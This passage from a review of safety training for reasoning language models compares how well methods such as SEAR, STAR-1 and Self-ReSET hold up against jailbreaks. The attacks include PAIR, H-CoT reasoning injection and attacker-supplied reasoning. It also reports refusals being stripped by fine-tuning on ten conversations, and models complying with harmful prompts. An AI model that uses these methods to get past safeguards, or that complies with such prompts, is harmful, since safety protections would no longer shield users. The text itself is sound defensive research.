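The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. A model trained in the same way with a reward for safe answers alone scored 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

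Here s is the share of attacks resisted and c is the share of harmless prompts answered. The formula gives a slightly higher score to a model with uneven rates than to one with even rates and the same average. A model that scores 1.00 and 0.80 gets 0.906, while one that scores 0.90 on both gets 0.900. The advantage of 0.038 is therefore encouraging but hard to interpret without the two separate rates.

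SEAR was also somewhat safer when attackers supplied the beginning of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its safety score was 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on answer safety alone and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. However, anyone who runs an open model trained this way can read the harmful reasoning that the training encouraged.

### Plain requests, jailbreaks and unfamiliar attacks

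Results on plain harmful requests overstate how well most repairs work. RealSafe-R1's 32-billion-parameter model scored a perfect 0.00 on StrongREJECT's plain requests, but some attacks still worked. Its score was 0.10, down from 0.61, when an attack misrepresented the purpose of the request. It was 0.27, down from 0.73, under PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the request. The model also complied fully with 31.8% of harmful prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

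STAR-1 shows the same pattern on Qwen3-8B. In the *Self-ReSET* experiments, it raised the share of safe answers to 100% on StrongREJECT and 98.3% on HarmBench, but only to 75.0% on WildJailbreak. Self-ReSET reached 95.1% on WildJailbreak, but part of its training data came from the plain prompts in that collection. Fortress is therefore probably the fairer test of unfamiliar attacks, and even Self-ReSET gave unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of the Fortress prompts.

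The hardest test was H-CoT, an attack that supplies reasoning in which the request gradually comes to seem less serious. These are the shares of safe answers from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen:

| Training | StrongREJECT | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.1% | 0% |
| STAR-1 | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| DAPO alone | 95.6% | 3.0% |
| Self-ReSET | 97.5% | 23.5% |

Safety training can appear to restore almost all of a model's safety on plain requests, yet give almost no protection against an attack on its reasoning. Training in recovery clearly helped, but the model still failed more than three-quarters of the time.

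Some attack tests are not demanding, and the low attack success rates that Chen and colleagues report are weak evidence of robustness. They used four automated attacks on 300 HarmBench requests, which succeeded on average 1.3% of the time against Beacon, 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against plain GRPO. Yet each of the four models they trained with plain GRPO gave harmful answers to at least 18.8% of HarmBench's direct requests. An attack should not make a model safer, so the two tests must have differed in their requests or in how strictly they scored answers.

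Safety training may generalise poorly because it teaches a model how to respond without teaching it to recognise what makes an answer harmful. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. The distilled Llama became worse at this task as safety training reduced its harmful answers. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen stayed close to random guessing. But fine-tuning on refusals might have made the models worse at following the judging instructions, so the result doesn't prove that they lack understanding.

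The same team then trained models only to judge their own answers, using about 6,000 critiques written by Claude Sonnet 4. They report that this protected against unfamiliar jailbreaks better than imitating safe answers did, and that it gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. Practice in judging answers improved the answers themselves, even though the critiques contained no refusals for the model to copy.

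### Does a repair survive more reasoning training?

Developers keep training their models, so a repair that disappears after the next round of training on mathematics would be of limited use. The repair studies mainly measured safety at the end of safety training, and there is little direct evidence on whether the improvements last through further training.

The closest test of whether restored refusals survive further reinforcement learning is by Lu and colleagues, who found that small OLMo models lost some of their refusals during reinforcement learning on math problems. Those models had not previously lost and regained their refusals, but there is no obvious reason to expect restored refusals to last longer than the original ones.

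Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to produce effective refusals in a reasoning model, and they take this to mean that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Such a repair needs little data, but the restored refusals may be just as easy to remove. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten short conversations.

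Developers can reduce the risk by training on safety and reasoning problems together, as Sun and colleagues do. Yong and Bach likewise mixed their 50 safety examples into the reasoning data from the start. The model then continues to be trained on refusals while it learns to reason. Mixing may not be enough on its own, since it only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments.
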